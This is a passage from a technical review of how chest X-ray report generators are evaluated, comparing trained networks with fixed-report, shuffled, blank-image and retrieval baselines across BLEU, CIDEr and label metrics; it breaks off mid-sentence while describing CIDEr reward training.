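Babar and colleagues used the 155,716 MIMIC-CXR studies that have a findings section. In ten-fold cross-validation, they selected or built each text using nine tenths of the reports and scored it on the rest. They lacked the computing power to train networks on so much data, so they took the scores of trained systems from Liu and colleagues' 2019 paper.

| Source of the report | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D | Accuracy |
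|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training report selected for BLEU-4 | 0.369 | 0.115 | 0.093 | 0.843 |
| Training report selected for CIDEr-D | 0.272 | 0.093 | 0.269 | 0.843 |
| Training report selected for accuracy | 0.310 | 0.083 | 0.053 | 0.871 |
| Joined frequent words | 0.448 | 0.107 | 0.120 | 0.754 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.318 | 0.093 | 0.967 | 0.849 |
| Liu and colleagues, CIDEr reward | 0.352 | 0.104 | 1.153 | 0.834 |
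| Liu and colleagues, accuracy reward | 0.294 | 0.094 | 0.956 | 0.868 |
| Liu and colleagues, both rewards | 0.313 | 0.103 | 1.046 | 0.867 |

The report selected for BLEU-4 scores 0.115 on that metric, and the meaningless joined text scores 0.107. Both beat the best trained system, which scores 0.104. Babar and colleagues removed all punctuation before scoring, so full stops did not raise these scores as they did in Pino and colleagues' example. The report selected for accuracy scores 0.871, compared with 0.868 for the network that had accuracy as its reward. That gap is no larger than the variation between folds (standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.005), and the trained systems were scored on a different test set, so the result is best read as a tie.

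Each of these wins comes from a different text. The report that wins on BLEU-4 has an accuracy of only 0.843, and the one that wins on accuracy has a BLEU-4 of only 0.083. The network with both rewards scores 0.103 on BLEU-4 and 0.867 on accuracy, and none of the four fixed texts matches it on both. A developer who reported both metrics would therefore have had a little evidence that the network did more than repeat one report.

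The trained systems lead by a wide margin on CIDEr, where the best of them scores 1.153 and the best fixed text scores 0.269. The size of this lead is doubtful because CIDEr values from the two papers are not comparable. The lead was much smaller where Babar and colleagues scored everything with their own code. In their table, their CIDEr-D report scored highest on this metric only among the fixed texts, although they write that it outperformed all others.

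### Scores on IU X-ray

Babar and colleagues trained the networks for IU X-ray themselves. They used 2,775 studies that had two views and a complete report, set aside 250 at random for testing, and repeated the split five times. The first network was Show, Attend and Tell, a 2015 captioning model that weights different image regions as it writes. The second was MRA, a 2018 system that writes the impression and then the findings sentence by sentence. The third was CDGPT2, which predicts tags from the image and passes them, with the image features, to a language model. The table gives the averages for findings and impression together as the target text. "Shuffled" means that they randomly reassigned the network's finished reports among the test patients.

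| Source of the report | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.358 | 0.105 | 0.298 | 0.330 | 0.870 |
| – shuffled | 0.334 | 0.088 | 0.285 | 0.290 | 0.862 |
| MRA | 0.322 | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.080 | 0.874 |
| – shuffled | 0.318 | 0.092 | 0.269 | 0.067 | 0.875 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.364 | 0.107 | 0.311 | 0.324 | 0.863 |
| – shuffled | 0.344 | 0.092 | 0.288 | 0.221 | 0.854 |
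| Training report selected for BLEU-4 | 0.437 | 0.130 | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.910 |
| Training report selected for CIDEr-D | 0.425 | 0.116 | 0.273 | 0.321 | 0.868 |
| Training report selected for accuracy | 0.331 | 0.067 | 0.231 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| Joined frequent words | 0.508 | 0.115 | 0.276 | 0.260 | 0.743 |

On this dataset, the single report selected for BLEU-4 beat all three networks on both BLEU-4 and accuracy. With the findings alone as the target, it scored 0.124 on BLEU-4 and 0.891 on accuracy, compared with 0.104 and 0.877 for Show, Attend and Tell. On ROUGE-L, Show, Attend and Tell and CDGPT2 were significantly better than every fixed text. On CIDEr-D, the best fixed report was within 0.01 of the best network.

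Babar and colleagues also used the dataset's tags to score normal and abnormal patients separately.

| Source of the report | BLEU-4, normal | BLEU-4, abnormal | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.893 | 0.855 |
| MRA | 0.107 | 0.080 | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Training report selected for BLEU-4 | 0.132 | 0.112 | 0.924 | 0.905 |
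| Training report selected for accuracy | 0.067 | 0.052 | 0.924 | 0.901 |
| Joined frequent words | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.734 | 0.748 |

The BLEU-4 report has an accuracy of 0.905 even on abnormal patients, because it gets credit for the findings they do not have. That is about 1.3 wrong labels out of 14 per patient, compared with about two for Show, Attend and Tell. Even for normal patients, the fixed report gets about one label in 14 wrong, either because its text mentions something abnormal or because the labeller and the dataset's tags disagree.

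The split also shows what share of test patients were normal, because a network's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on normal and abnormal patients, weighted by the size of each group. Show, Attend and Tell had an accuracy of 0.893 on normal patients, 0.855 on abnormal patients and 0.870 overall, which implies that about 39% of patients were normal. The fixed reports therefore did well on a test set in which most patients were tagged abnormal.

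### What a small fall after shuffling can show

Shuffling lowered the accuracy of Show, Attend and Tell from 0.870 to 0.862. (The paper's abstract compares 0.862 with 0.877, which comes from the experiment on findings alone.) MRA's accuracy rose by 0.001. Babar and colleagues concluded that the networks made no effective use of the image and had learned something close to a single report. As further evidence, they found that about four different sentences were enough to produce the networks' reports for the whole corpus.

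How much a score should fall depends on the metric as well as on the network. For accuracy on a single finding, simple algebra gives the answer. If a share p of patients has the finding, a random shuffle lowers accuracy on average by

fall = 2p(1 − p) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of patients without the finding whose reports do not mention it. The bracket is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for a fixed report or random guessing. The factor in front depends only on how common the finding is, and equals 0.095 when 5% of patients have it and 0.02 when 1% do. So at 1%, shuffling the reports would lower even a perfect system's score by only two percentage points, because most patients would receive a report from someone else who doesn't have the finding either.

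The formula also lets us compare the fall of 0.008 with the fall expected from a perfect system. Shuffling a perfect system's output would give each patient a radiologist's report chosen at random, and Pino and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.894 for such reports on IU X-ray. A perfect system's accuracy would therefore fall by about 0.106. The fall for Show, Attend and Tell was about 8% of that, and the fall for CDGPT2 was about the same. These estimates are rough because the two groups used different test patients and target texts, but they are consistent with networks that had learned very little about the listed diseases.

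A test set of 250 patients is too small to distinguish a very small effect of shuffling from no effect. A change of 0.008 is 28 labels out of 3,500. Babar and colleagues tested each difference with 1,000 bootstrap samples (new test sets drawn with replacement from the original) and found only one significant fall after shuffling, in CDGPT2's ROUGE-L. But a difference that isn't significant in a small test can still be real. CDGPT2 also lost 32% of its CIDEr-D, which favours unusual phrases, and Show, Attend and Tell lost 16% of its BLEU-4. In the separate radiologist assessment, over a third of CDGPT2's reports on abnormal X-rays were accurate, which a system that always writes the same normal text could hardly achieve. This suggests that CDGPT2 does use the X-ray to some extent, so "no better than unconditioned baselines" is a better description of its scores than of the network.

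In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) shuffled reports to test metrics instead of generators. They used 50 MIMIC-CXR studies with four candidate reports each, in which six radiologists had counted the errors, and measured how often each metric ranked the candidates as the radiologists did. They then reassigned the reports to other studies 20 times and measured the agreement again. Agreement with the correct pairing was 4.8 standard deviations above the shuffled average for GREEN and 6.0 for RadFact, both based on language models, and 3.5 for RadGraph-F1. It was only 1.4 for ROUGE-L, 1.3 for CheXbert-F1 and −0.1 for BLEU-4.

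BLEU-4 therefore agreed with the radiologists no better on the right patients than on the wrong ones. The test was hard for such metrics because the candidates were real reports of other patients, selected for their high scores on one of four automatic metrics. That may have left few differences in wording for BLEU to detect. Still, Babar and colleagues used BLEU, ROUGE-L and a label metric, and a small fall in any of these scores may reflect a weak metric as much as a network that does not use the image.

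A large fall in score would not prove that a network detects disease either. Hospitals use portable X-ray machines mainly for patients too ill to move. A network that recognised only the type of machine could write reports typical of those patients, and its score would drop when shuffling assigned those reports to outpatients.

A controlled swap avoids some of these problems. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, including two language models that received only the question. They kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, chosen to have either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. A system that reads the finding should keep its answer when the label is the same and change it when the label is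 opposite. Of each system's correct answers, they calculated the share that changed under the opposite label minus the share that changed under the same label. Given how they chose the swaps, this difference equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement images. This is the bracketed term in the formula above, without the factor that makes rare findings barely affect the result.

On this scale, where 100 is perfect, the three multimodal models that used the image scored between 23 and 31. A simple classifier trained on image features alone scored 42. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything and scored zero. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label and 13.6% when the replacement had the same label, so its answers changed with the image but did not track the finding. Randomly shuffling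 the answers would show little gain from the image for either model, and only the controlled swap distinguishes a model that ignores the X-ray from one that responds to it unreliably. None of these systems had to write a report, so the figures do not apply directly to report generators.

### Newer generators and blank images

The networks in the 2021 experiments were small and trained on about 2,500 studies, and the oldest design dated from 2015. By the error counts in *RadMatch* (2026), the best current generators make 0.37 significant errors per IU X-ray report, fewer than the 0.65 significant findings that a normal report would miss on average. Current generators therefore seem to do better than one fixed text on this dataset, at least when the metric counts clinical errors.

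An empty report can still score well on other metrics. Schwartz and colleagues compared MAIRA-2's reports on 150 MIMIC-CXR studies with a report that contained no findings at all. The empty report outscored MAIRA-2 on 1.0% to 90.7% of the studies, depending on the metric. Metrics that agreed with radiologists to a similar degree differed widely on this test, so a good correlation with expert judgement does not guarantee that a metric will give low scores to reports that ignore the image.

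In *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an all-black image to their own system, RadCarve, and six other generators. They compared each system's output with its average over 500 real X-rays. The table shows the number of sentences, how many of 12 CheXbert categories the report mentions at all, and how many it describes as present or uncertain.

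| System | Sentences, real → black | Categories mentioned, real → black | Present or uncertain, real → black |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 5.5 → 6 | 2.8 → 2 | 0.9 → 0 |
| RGRG | 7.8 → 3 | 5.1 → 3 | 1.5 → 0 |
| R2Gen-Mamba | 4.6 → 4 | 3.6 → 4 | 0.6 → 1 |
| PriorRG | 3.7 → 3 | 3.5 → 2 | 2.2 → 1 |
| ChEX | 6.7 → 6 | 4.6 → 3 | 2.9 → 1 |
| CURE | 41.4 → 36 | 8.1 → 7 | 4.3 → 3 |
| RadCarve | 7.0 → 1 | 4.9 → 0 | 1.6 → 0 |

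All seven systems still wrote a report for the black image. MAIRA-2 and RGRG mentioned diseases only to rule them out, much as a normal template does. ChEX described a mildly enlarged heart, and CURE reported a new opacity that might be pneumonia. RadCarve wrote a single sentence saying that little had changed since an earlier study, although it had received no earlier study. Most of the counts changed, so the systems were not producing one fixed report regardless of input. The test is limited because it used only one black image, Yang and colleagues did not score the reports, and a network that was never trained on black images may behave differently on real X-rays.

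Blank-image tests are more informative when researchers also vary how much text the network already has. According to Yang and colleagues, Cheng and Subramanian (2026) compared real and blank images while supplying increasing amounts of the preceding report. The gap in performance narrowed as the text grew, which suggests that later sentences depend more on earlier sentences than on the X-ray. *CWCD* (2026) reports a similar pattern inside a network: as it wrote, its attention to the image fell and its attention to the earlier text rose. Once such a network has written "cardiomegaly", it tends to add pulmonary oedema, which often accompanies an enlarged heart, even if the X-ray shows none. Attention weights are indirect evidence, since a network can give an input little weight and still depend on it. A score for the whole report could easily hide this effect, because a network might use the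 image for its opening sentences and predict the rest from the preceding text.

A model's output without a usable X-ray also depends on the task. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that used the image said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency in *Mirage*, where they asked Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, to describe and diagnose medical images they had not supplied. Across 200 attempts per image type, including chest X-rays, diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal results and refusals combined, possibly because a request for a diagnosis implies that there is something to find.

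Asadi and colleagues also report a result much like the single-report one. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the held-out test set, it outscored all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than ten percent. Like the fixed reports, it scored well because of regularities in the text.

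None of these studies directly repeats the 2021 shuffle on newer systems by reassigning a current generator's finished reports to other patients and rescoring them. The nearest equivalent in question answering is *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which tested ten base models with blank images and with real images that did not belong to the question. Before training, the models gave ungrounded answers to between 45% and 88% of these inputs. Training them to decline reduced this to between 3% and 18% and eliminated it for blank images, though the models also began to refuse some valid images. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, as would happen if two patients' chest X-rays were mixed up.

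## Copying the report of a similar X-ray

Babar and colleagues randomly reassigned generated reports to other patients, and most scores hardly changed. A stronger baseline, the nearest-neighbour report, copies the report of the patient whose X-ray is most similar.

*Diagnostic Captioning* (2021), a survey of systems that turn medical images into text, found that most researchers used encoder-decoder networks and neglected retrieval. It also found that reusing text from similar examinations often beat far more complex methods. The advantage depends on the dataset and the metric. Copied reports scored below a fixed normal report on every word-overlap metric on IU X-ray, but they have done better on MIMIC-CXR, mainly on disease labels.

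### Random, copied and generated reports on MIMIC-CXR

*Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Boag, Hsu et al., 2020) compared several simple methods with neural networks on MIMIC-CXR. One method copied a random training report, and another copied the report of the most similar training X-ray (the nearest neighbour). Another used n-gram language models, which generate text one word at a time based on how often each word follows the previous few words in the training reports. A model that uses the previous two words will continue "no pleural" with "effusion", but it can't take into account anything earlier in the sentence.

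Random reports scored higher than n-gram text on BLEU and CIDEr, even though the n-gram text was clinically more accurate. This is probably because a random report consists of complete sentences by a radiologist, many of which other radiologists repeat word for word. Each repeated sentence gives a run of four or more matching words, which BLEU-4 and the longer phrases in CIDEr require. An n-gram model gets short sequences right but joins them in ways no radiologist would, which breaks up the long runs.

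A label metric checks only whether a text correctly affirms or denies each finding, so clumsy text can score well without long runs of matching words. A random report also describes another patient's diseases. For a finding in 20% of patients, it agrees with the reference in 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of cases, while a text that always denies the finding is right in 80%. An n-gram model that mostly strings together common normal phrases could therefore beat random reports on label accuracy without any knowledge of the patient. The result is a strong reason to distrust BLEU and CIDEr rankings of weak methods, but it is little evidence that n-gram text is good. However, the more sophisticated models did best on both kinds of score.

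In *Learning to Generate Clinically Coherent Chest X-Ray Reports*, Lovelace and Mortazavi (2020) describe the earlier study's nearest-neighbour baseline as surprisingly effective, especially on clinical measures. They built their own version for MIMIC-CXR findings sections, using image vectors from a pre-trained convolutional network. They compared it with two recurrent captioning models and a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. They then trained the transformer further so that the CheXpert labels of its reports would agree with those of the reference reports.

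| Source of the report | CIDEr | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour report | 0.125 | 0.367 | 0.095 | 0.335 | 0.206 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.278 | 0.370 | 0.128 | 0.282 | 0.101 |
| Adaptive Attention | 0.299 | 0.384 | 0.134 | 0.347 | 0.163 |
| Transformer | 0.318 | 0.409 | 0.144 | 0.398 | 0.214 |
| Transformer, further training | 0.316 | 0.415 | 0.146 | 0.411 | 0.228 |

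The copied reports have the lowest word-overlap scores, and their CIDEr is less than half that of any trained model. But their macro F1 is twice that of Show, Attend and Tell and close to the transformer's. Anyone comparing these systems on CIDEr alone would have rejected copying for a network that recognised far fewer of the rarer diseases.

Copying a random report gives a baseline for these scores. For a finding with prevalence p, precision, recall and F1 all equal p on average. The label frequencies in MIMIC-CXR average about 13% over the 14 categories, so random copying should have a macro F1 of roughly 0.13. The nearest-neighbour reports score well above this, so similarity between images does carry information about disease. Show, Attend and Tell scores slightly below it. The comparison is rough because the label frequencies come mainly from impression sections, not findings sections.

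Precision and recall help explain the difference. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of positive labels in a system's reports to those in the references. In the pooled figures from Lovelace and Mortazavi, this ratio is 94% for copied reports (0.324/0.346), 76% for the transformer and 63% for Show, Attend and Tell. Copied reports mention diseases about as often as radiologists do because radiologists wrote them, while the trained networks mention them less often. Liu and colleagues also found that nearest-neighbour reports had the highest recall in their comparison, and attributed this to the tendency of generated text to favour common words.

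The copied reports still had a precision of only 0.346, so about two in three of their positive labels did not match the new patient's reference report.

### Matching an X-ray to the text of a report

A nearest-neighbour search compares images and takes whatever text belongs to the closest one. CXR-RePaiR, which Endo, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Retrieval-Based Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using a Pre-trained Contrastive Language-Image Model*, compares the new X-ray with the reports themselves. One encoder turns images into vectors and another turns texts into vectors of the same length. Training moves each image towards its own report and away from other reports in the batch. For image xᵢ with report rᵢ, the loss is

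loss = − log [ exp(s(xᵢ, rᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, rⱼ)/τ) ],

where s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all reports in the batch, and τ controls how strongly small differences count. A corresponding term starts from the report and compares it with all the images. After training, the system computes the similarity between a new X-ray and every stored report and returns the text with the highest value.

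Suppose an X-ray has a similarity of 0.8 with its own report and 0.6 and 0.2 with two others. With τ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Nearly all of this loss comes from the report at 0.6. If that report describes another patient with the same disease, or is another normal report in slightly different words, it would have been a good answer. Training still lowers its similarity to the X-ray, because the loss is defined with only one correct report per image.

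van Sonsbeek and Worring (2023), in *X-TRA*, point to another weakness of this approach. In ordinary photographs the overall appearance usually identifies the subject, but chest X-rays all look broadly alike, and the sign of disease may be small. They therefore trained their retrieval system further to predict disease labels from its image and text vectors.

Endo and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.352 on CheXpert, 7.98% better than earlier methods. The CheXpert data came from a different hospital than their training reports. When they compressed the collection of stored reports, performance stayed similar and the system ran 70% faster than the best generative model.

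Jeong, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Image-Text Matching Improves Retrieval-based Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, argue that cosine similarity is too coarse for choosing the final report. Their system, X-REM, uses it only to narrow the collection to 50 candidates. Another network then takes the image and one candidate at a time and estimates whether they belong to the same study. Processing them together lets the network relate individual words to parts of the image, which is not possible when comparing two separate vectors.

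The training examples for this network include two kinds of mismatched reports. One kind is a random report with different disease labels from the correct one. The other differs from the correct report by as few labels as possible, for instance by only one finding that the patient doesn't have, so the network must learn to tell nearly correct reports from correct ones. Finally, X-REM joins up to two of the best reports, using a language model to reject any candidate that repeats or contradicts the text already chosen.

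Jeong and colleagues compared X-REM with other systems on MIMIC-CXR. They took several scores from an earlier evaluation that used the same test data. In the table, label similarity is the cosine similarity between the two reports' 14 CheXbert labels, and a lower RadCliQ is better.

| Section | System | RadCliQ | RadGraph-F1 | Label similarity | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | X-REM | 3.781 | 0.133 | 0.384 | 0.084 |
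| Impression | CXR-RePaiR | 4.121 | 0.090 | 0.379 | 0.055 |
| Impression | BLIP (generator) | 4.313 | 0.046 | 0.309 | 0.030 |
| Findings | M2 Trans (generator) | 3.277 | 0.244 | 0.452 | 0.220 |
| Findings | X-REM | 3.585 | 0.181 | 0.381 | 0.186 |
| Findings | CvT2DistilGPT2 (generator) | 3.617 | 0.183 | 0.375 | 0.196 |

For impressions, both retrieval systems beat BLIP, a general captioning model that Jeong and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR. For findings, X-REM roughly ties with one generator and loses to the other, M2 Trans, on every metric. M2 Trans had an advantage because its image encoder was also trained on CheXpert. X-REM improves on CXR-RePaiR mostly in wording and RadGraph-F1, and its label similarity is only 0.005 higher.

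When X-REM joins more reports together, its label similarity falls and its RadGraph-F1 rises. With one report, label similarity was 0.420 and RadGraph-F1 was 0.109. With two, they were 0.384 and 0.133, and with three, they were 0.358 and 0.134. Each additional report, written for another patient, adds statements that may match but also diseases that don't. Jeong and colleagues chose two reports, even though RadCliQ was slightly better with one, because most of the other scores improved.

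Four radiologists then rated impressions for 60 studies without knowing where the text came from. They scored every line from 0 (no error) to 4 (an error with emergency consequences), and each report took the score of its worst line.

| Source of the impression | Ratings | No error | Urgent or emergency error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-REM | 118 | 18% | 52% |
| CXR-RePaiR | 69 | 9% | 55% |
| Original radiologist | 53 | 34% | 36% |

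X-REM's reports were error-free twice as often as CXR-RePaiR's, but more than half still contained an error that the raters considered urgent or worse. On the 40 studies with ratings for both systems, the average severity of the worst error was 2.11 for X-REM, only slightly lower than the 2.29 for CXR-RePaiR. The raters also found urgent errors in over a third of the original reports. They saw one image per study, whereas the original radiologists had earlier images and the reason for the examination, so some of these errors may be facts that the raters couldn't check.

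Jeong and colleagues stress that retrieval has the advantage of using human-written reports, which are coherent. Radiologists rarely contradict themselves within one report, while generated text sometimes does. Joining two reports gives up part of this advantage, which is why X-REM needs its filter. A coherent report can still fail to match the patient's X-ray.

### Copying against newer generators

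Simple copying has remained hard to beat on disease labels. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) compared its system, SAE-Rad, with copying on the official MIMIC-CXR test set. SAE-Rad breaks an X-ray's numerical representation into features, such as one that responds to pacemakers. A language model describes each feature based on the reports of the training images in which that feature was strongest. For a new X-ray, the language model combines the descriptions of the active features into a report.

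Abdulaal and colleagues ran CheXagent, a model trained on 1.1 million scans, but took the scores of MAIRA-1 and MAIRA-2 from earlier papers because those systems were not publicly available. RadFact, one of the metrics, uses a language model to check whether each sentence in either report is supported by the other.

| Source of the report | BLEU-4 | METEOR | RadFact | Macro F1, 5 findings | Macro F1, 14 | Micro F1, 14 |
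|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour report | 0.031 | 0.235 | 0.300 | 0.383 | 0.255 | 0.428 |
| CheXagent | 0.037 | 0.211 | 0.369 | 0.315 | 0.225 | 0.381 |
| SAE-Rad | 0.019 | 0.291 | 0.372 | 0.472 | 0.343 | 0.532 |
| MAIRA-1 | 0.142 | 0.333 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.386 | 0.557 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.231 | 0.417 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.416 | 0.581 |

Copying the report of a similar X-ray scores higher than CheXagent on all the label metrics but clearly lower on RadFact. RadFact checks whole sentences, so a finding reported on the wrong side can lower the score. The label metrics miss that error and most others that a copied report could contain.

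Copying scores worse than the MAIRA systems on every metric in the table. This is better evidence of progress than a lead over a fixed normal report, because nearest-neighbour reports already have a radiologist's style and a realistic rate of disease. The comparison still isn't controlled, since the MAIRA scores come from other evaluations and MAIRA-2 was trained on 510,848 X-rays from four datasets. SAE-Rad, whose language model wasn't trained to imitate the style of MIMIC-CXR reports, has the lowest BLEU-4 of the five in the table but a much higher label F1 than copying.

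X-TRA's retrieved reports, by contrast, scored well on two word-overlap metrics but were not scored on clinical correctness. In van Sonsbeek and Worring's comparison, which took the generators' scores from other papers, the retrieved reports had a ROUGE-L of 0.339, higher than all but one of the generators with a ROUGE-L score, and a METEOR of 0.296, higher than the best generator's 0.201. Their BLEU-4 of 0.085 was lower than every generator's. Van Sonsbeek and Worring explain that X-TRA retrieves reports with the same set of labels, which helps on metrics that reward overall similarity.

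The METEOR lead is especially doubtful. Lovelace and Mortazavi's copied reports had a METEOR of 0.139 and a BLEU-4 of 0.095, while Abdulaal and colleagues' had a higher METEOR, 0.235, and a much lower BLEU-4, 0.031. Differences in the test data may explain some of this, but both metrics measure word overlap, so the fact that they moved in opposite directions suggests that the calculations differ too. A METEOR gap of 0.095 between papers could then come from the scoring software.

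### The best report already in the collection

Every copying method has a ceiling, because it can only return reports that exist. To find that ceiling for a metric m, take each test patient's reference report y and search the whole training collection R for

r*(y) = argmax m(r, y), over all reports r in R.

The average of m(r*(y), y) over the test patients is the upper bound on the m score of any method that copies one report per patient from R. The search uses the reference report, so nobody could run it on a new patient. Unlike Babar and colleagues' search, it chooses a separate text for each patient.

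According to Jeong and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2022) found that this upper bound is high and that existing retrieval systems fall far short of it, often because their similarity measure fails to select the ideal report. If this is right, the collection already contains a suitable report for most patients, and the main problem is finding it. This motivated X-REM's more detailed matching score.

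However, a high ceiling is better evidence about the collection on some metrics than on others. Fourteen yes-or-no labels allow at most 16,384 combinations, and real reports use far fewer. X-REM retrieves findings from a collection of 123,839 studies, which probably contains an exact label match for most patients. A ceiling near 1 on labels would therefore show little more than that the collection is large. Stock normal reports also raise the ceiling, because a test report with an exact duplicate in the collection would reach the maximum on almost any metric.

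The report with the most word overlap may be clinically wrong. If the collection held the three short texts that Pino and colleagues scored in 2021, a search for the highest BLEU score would select the one that reported both findings as absent.

A search over more than 100,000 reports makes this worse, because it finds the reports that the metric gives the highest scores, whether or not they deserve them. The candidates that BLEU-4 failed to rank in Schwartz and colleagues' test came from this kind of search. The upper bound is therefore a limit on the score and doesn't measure how many patients have a clinically acceptable report in the collection. Only expert readers could determine that number.

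### What comes with another patient's report

Copying is a shortcut even though it uses the image. The system matches X-rays by overall similarity, then copies every statement in the matched report, including those unrelated to that similarity. The copied text may mention devices that the new patient does not have, give the distance from a tube's tip to a landmark in the other patient's chest, or state that an opacity has grown since last week.

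Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) observed that systems trained on real reports often refer to previous examinations that do not exist. They removed these references from the reports used by their system, CXR-ReDonE, which otherwise works like CXR-RePaiR, and they report that nearly all the invented comparisons disappeared. Removing the references works well because they are never appropriate when the system receives a single X-ray. Mentions of a catheter or a missing breast are harder to handle because they are correct for some patients.

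Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, measured how often findings from other patients enter a generated report. Their system gives the new X-ray and the reports of the three most similar training studies to LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, which writes a report rather than copying one outright. They define a retrieval-induced hallucination as a finding that appears in the generated report and in at least one retrieved report but not in the reference report. They tested the system on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies with no retrieved reports, with similar ones, and with reports chosen to conflict with the patient's findings.

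| Text supplied with the X-ray | Any unsupported finding | Unsupported finding also in the supplied text | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0% | 0.201 |
| Three similar reports | 80% | 76% | 0.402 |
| Three conflicting reports | 98% | 98% | 0.043 |

When the model was given similar reports, its F1 doubled, but the share of its reports with an unsupported finding rose from 32% to 80%, which a developer looking only at F1 would have missed. F1 could rise because it counts the additional correct findings as well as the false ones, and the model had found very little by itself. In 55 studies, retrieval recovered a true finding that the model had missed with only the X-ray.

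Some overlap with the retrieved reports could be coincidence. To estimate how much, Idoko and colleagues checked the reports that the model had written without retrieval against the retrieved texts it had not received. An unsupported finding occurred in those texts in 18% of studies, far below 76%. The wording is even clearer evidence of copying. When the model received similar reports, 95% of its outputs contained at least eight consecutive words that occurred in a retrieved report but not in the reference, compared with none of the outputs written without retrieval. The median longest run with retrieval was 17 words. The copied passages included the position of a catheter tip, a goitre "as seen on prior CT" and the absence of a right breast.

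Image similarity also did a poor job of separating healthy patients from sick ones in this study. For 24 of the 28 patients with no disease label, at least one of the three retrieved reports was abnormal, though it is hard to retrieve three normal reports when most of the collection is abnormal. Copying only the most similar report would still have given 15 of these 28 patients a report with some disease. Over all 100 studies, the most similar report contained on average about one finding that the reference lacked, and covered a third of the findings that the reference contained.

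These rates may not carry over to larger systems. The 100 studies came from only 27 patients, and the collection held just 400 studies, which makes a good match less likely. LLaVA-1.5 has no specialist training in radiology and missed findings in most reports under every condition. The rates may also count some correct findings as unsupported, because a radiologist's report can omit things that are visible in the image. Abdulaal and colleagues show an X-ray for which SAE-Rad correctly reported a dialysis catheter that the radiologist's report didn't mention.

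Rejecting retrieved reports whose images are not similar enough would have done little to prevent hallucinations in this study. The similarity of the closest match ranged only from 0.860 to 0.979, and its average was almost the same when a hallucination followed (0.944) as when none did (0.941). When Idoko and colleagues divided the X-ray studies into four groups from least to most similar, the hallucination rates were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. With 25 studies per group, they could have missed a modest relationship, but nothing in these results suggests that high similarity makes a report safe to use.

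Selecting retrieved reports by disease worked better. Keeping only those whose labels sufficiently overlapped with the reference report's labels reduced the number of unsupported findings available to the model by 61%, from 2.18 to 0.84 per study, without losing any correct ones. This is a best case because a working system would not have the reference report's labels. Using labels from the model's own first attempt instead reduced coverage of the true findings from 60% to 16%, because that attempt had missed so many of them.

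Song, Subramanyam and colleagues (2024) had already built a practical version of this idea in *LaB-RAG*. Simple classifiers predict the labels from the X-ray, and the system retrieves the five most similar studies whose labels match the prediction exactly. A general language model writes the new report from the reports of those five studies and the predicted labels, without receiving the image. On MIMIC-CXR findings, LaB-RAG had a higher CheXbert F1 than CXR-RePaiR, X-REM and the trained generators in the comparison.

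That result has the same weakness as CNN-TRG's, because CheXbert labels were used both to build the reports and to score them. Matching labels also cannot prevent most of the copying that Idoko and colleagues found, because CheXbert puts catheters and pacemakers in one category, "Support Devices", and has none for a goitre or a missing breast.

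## Training for word overlap: the 2019 CIDEr reward experiment

Reinforcement learning ties a system to its metric even more closely than LaB-RAG's use of CheXbert labels did, because developers adjust the network to raise its score on that metric. If the metric gives high scores to normal templates, this training may push the network towards writing them.

The method comes from ordinary image captioning. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) trained captioning networks directly on CIDEr and raised the best CIDEr score on a public benchmark by 9%. *Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Reinforced Agent for Medical Image Report Generation* (2018) applied the idea to chest X-rays, rewarding each new sentence for how much it raised the CIDEr score of the report so far. In 2019, Liu and colleagues trained one network with three rewards: CIDEr, agreement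 on disease labels, and both together.

### How the network writes and learns

The network's convolutional encoder divides the X-ray into an 8 × 8 grid and produces a vector of features for each of the 64 squares. A recurrent network takes the average of these vectors and produces a topic for each sentence. With each topic it also produces a number between 0 and 1, and the report ends once this number exceeds 0.5. A second recurrent network turns each topic into words, weighting the grid squares as it does so. Similar topics lead to similar sentences, which suits reports full of stock phrases.

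Liu and colleagues first trained the network to predict the next word, for 64 passes through the data. Another 64 passes of reinforcement learning followed. In this stage the network writes two reports for each X-ray. For the sampled report Z, it draws each word at random according to its predicted probabilities. For the greedy report Zᵍ, it takes the most probable word every time. CIDEr-D compares both with the reference report Z*, and training minimises

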